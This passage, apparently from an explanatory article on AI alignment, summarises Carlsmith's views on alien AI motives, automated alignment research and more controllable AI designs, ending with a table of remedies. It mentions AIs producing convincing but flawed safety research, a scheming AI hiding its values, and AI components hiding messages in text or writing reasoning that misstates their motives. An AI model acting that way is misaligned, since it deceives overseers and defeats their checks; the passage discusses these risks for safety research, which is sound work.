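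*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) considers this last danger serious even if the AIs doing the research are not scheming. Much of the work involves vague tasks whose results are hard to check, so AIs could produce convincing research with errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had made the next system safe. The agents in the August study avoided much of this difficulty because they worked on faults with ready-made tests. Their success is good evidence that this kind of work can be automated, but much weaker evidence that the search for motives nobody has yet described can be.

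### A more controllable way of building AI

If research on machine learning can't make AI motives less alien, Carlsmith thinks that by the time anyone builds superintelligence, developers could either find a way to manage alien motives even in a system that capable or switch to a way of building AI that gives them more precise control. He thinks people should put a lot of effort into making that switch possible, and that finding such an alternative should be a key goal of automated research.

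One example would be a return to something like ordinary programming, where the programmer understands from the beginning how the system works. Someone could still program such a system with a harmful goal, such as maximizing paperclips, but the system would be less likely to acquire one that nobody chose.

Carlsmith admits this is mostly a hope. No alternative comes close to machine learning in ability, and he can't say what the new method would be. He doesn't expect developers to switch before they have AIs of roughly human ability, since those AIs would do much of the work of finding the new method.

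A less drastic option is to build an AI from many components that communicate in writing, as the departments of a company do. People could then read the plans without having to understand what happens inside each component. Carlsmith warns that the components might hide messages in the text, or that what they write might not reflect what drives their decisions. The strange vocabulary in o3's reasoning suggests that the text might also become unreadable without anyone intending to hide anything.

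| Kind | What would remove it | Best evidence so far | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien concepts | Training the AI towards human categories, or people learning its concepts | Vision networks that learned from human judgements of similarity; grandmasters who learned some of AlphaZero's ideas | Near misses are hard to detect, and a system more able than people may need concepts they lack |
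| Alien terminal values | Changing what the AI wants | Inoculation prompting and concept ablation, which greatly reduced unwanted traits on new subjects | Someone must first recognize the value, and a scheming AI would hide it |
| Alien sensitivities | Making the AI ignore the feature | Adversarial training, which raised accuracy on altered pictures from about 46 to 75 per cent | Protection may not extend to new kinds of change, and cures for other faults can leave new triggers |
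| Unpredictable extrapolation | Forecasting the behaviour correctly | Forecasts from experiments on similar models, and from the direction in which training data pushes a model | The situations that matter most may be unlike any that researchers can safely study |
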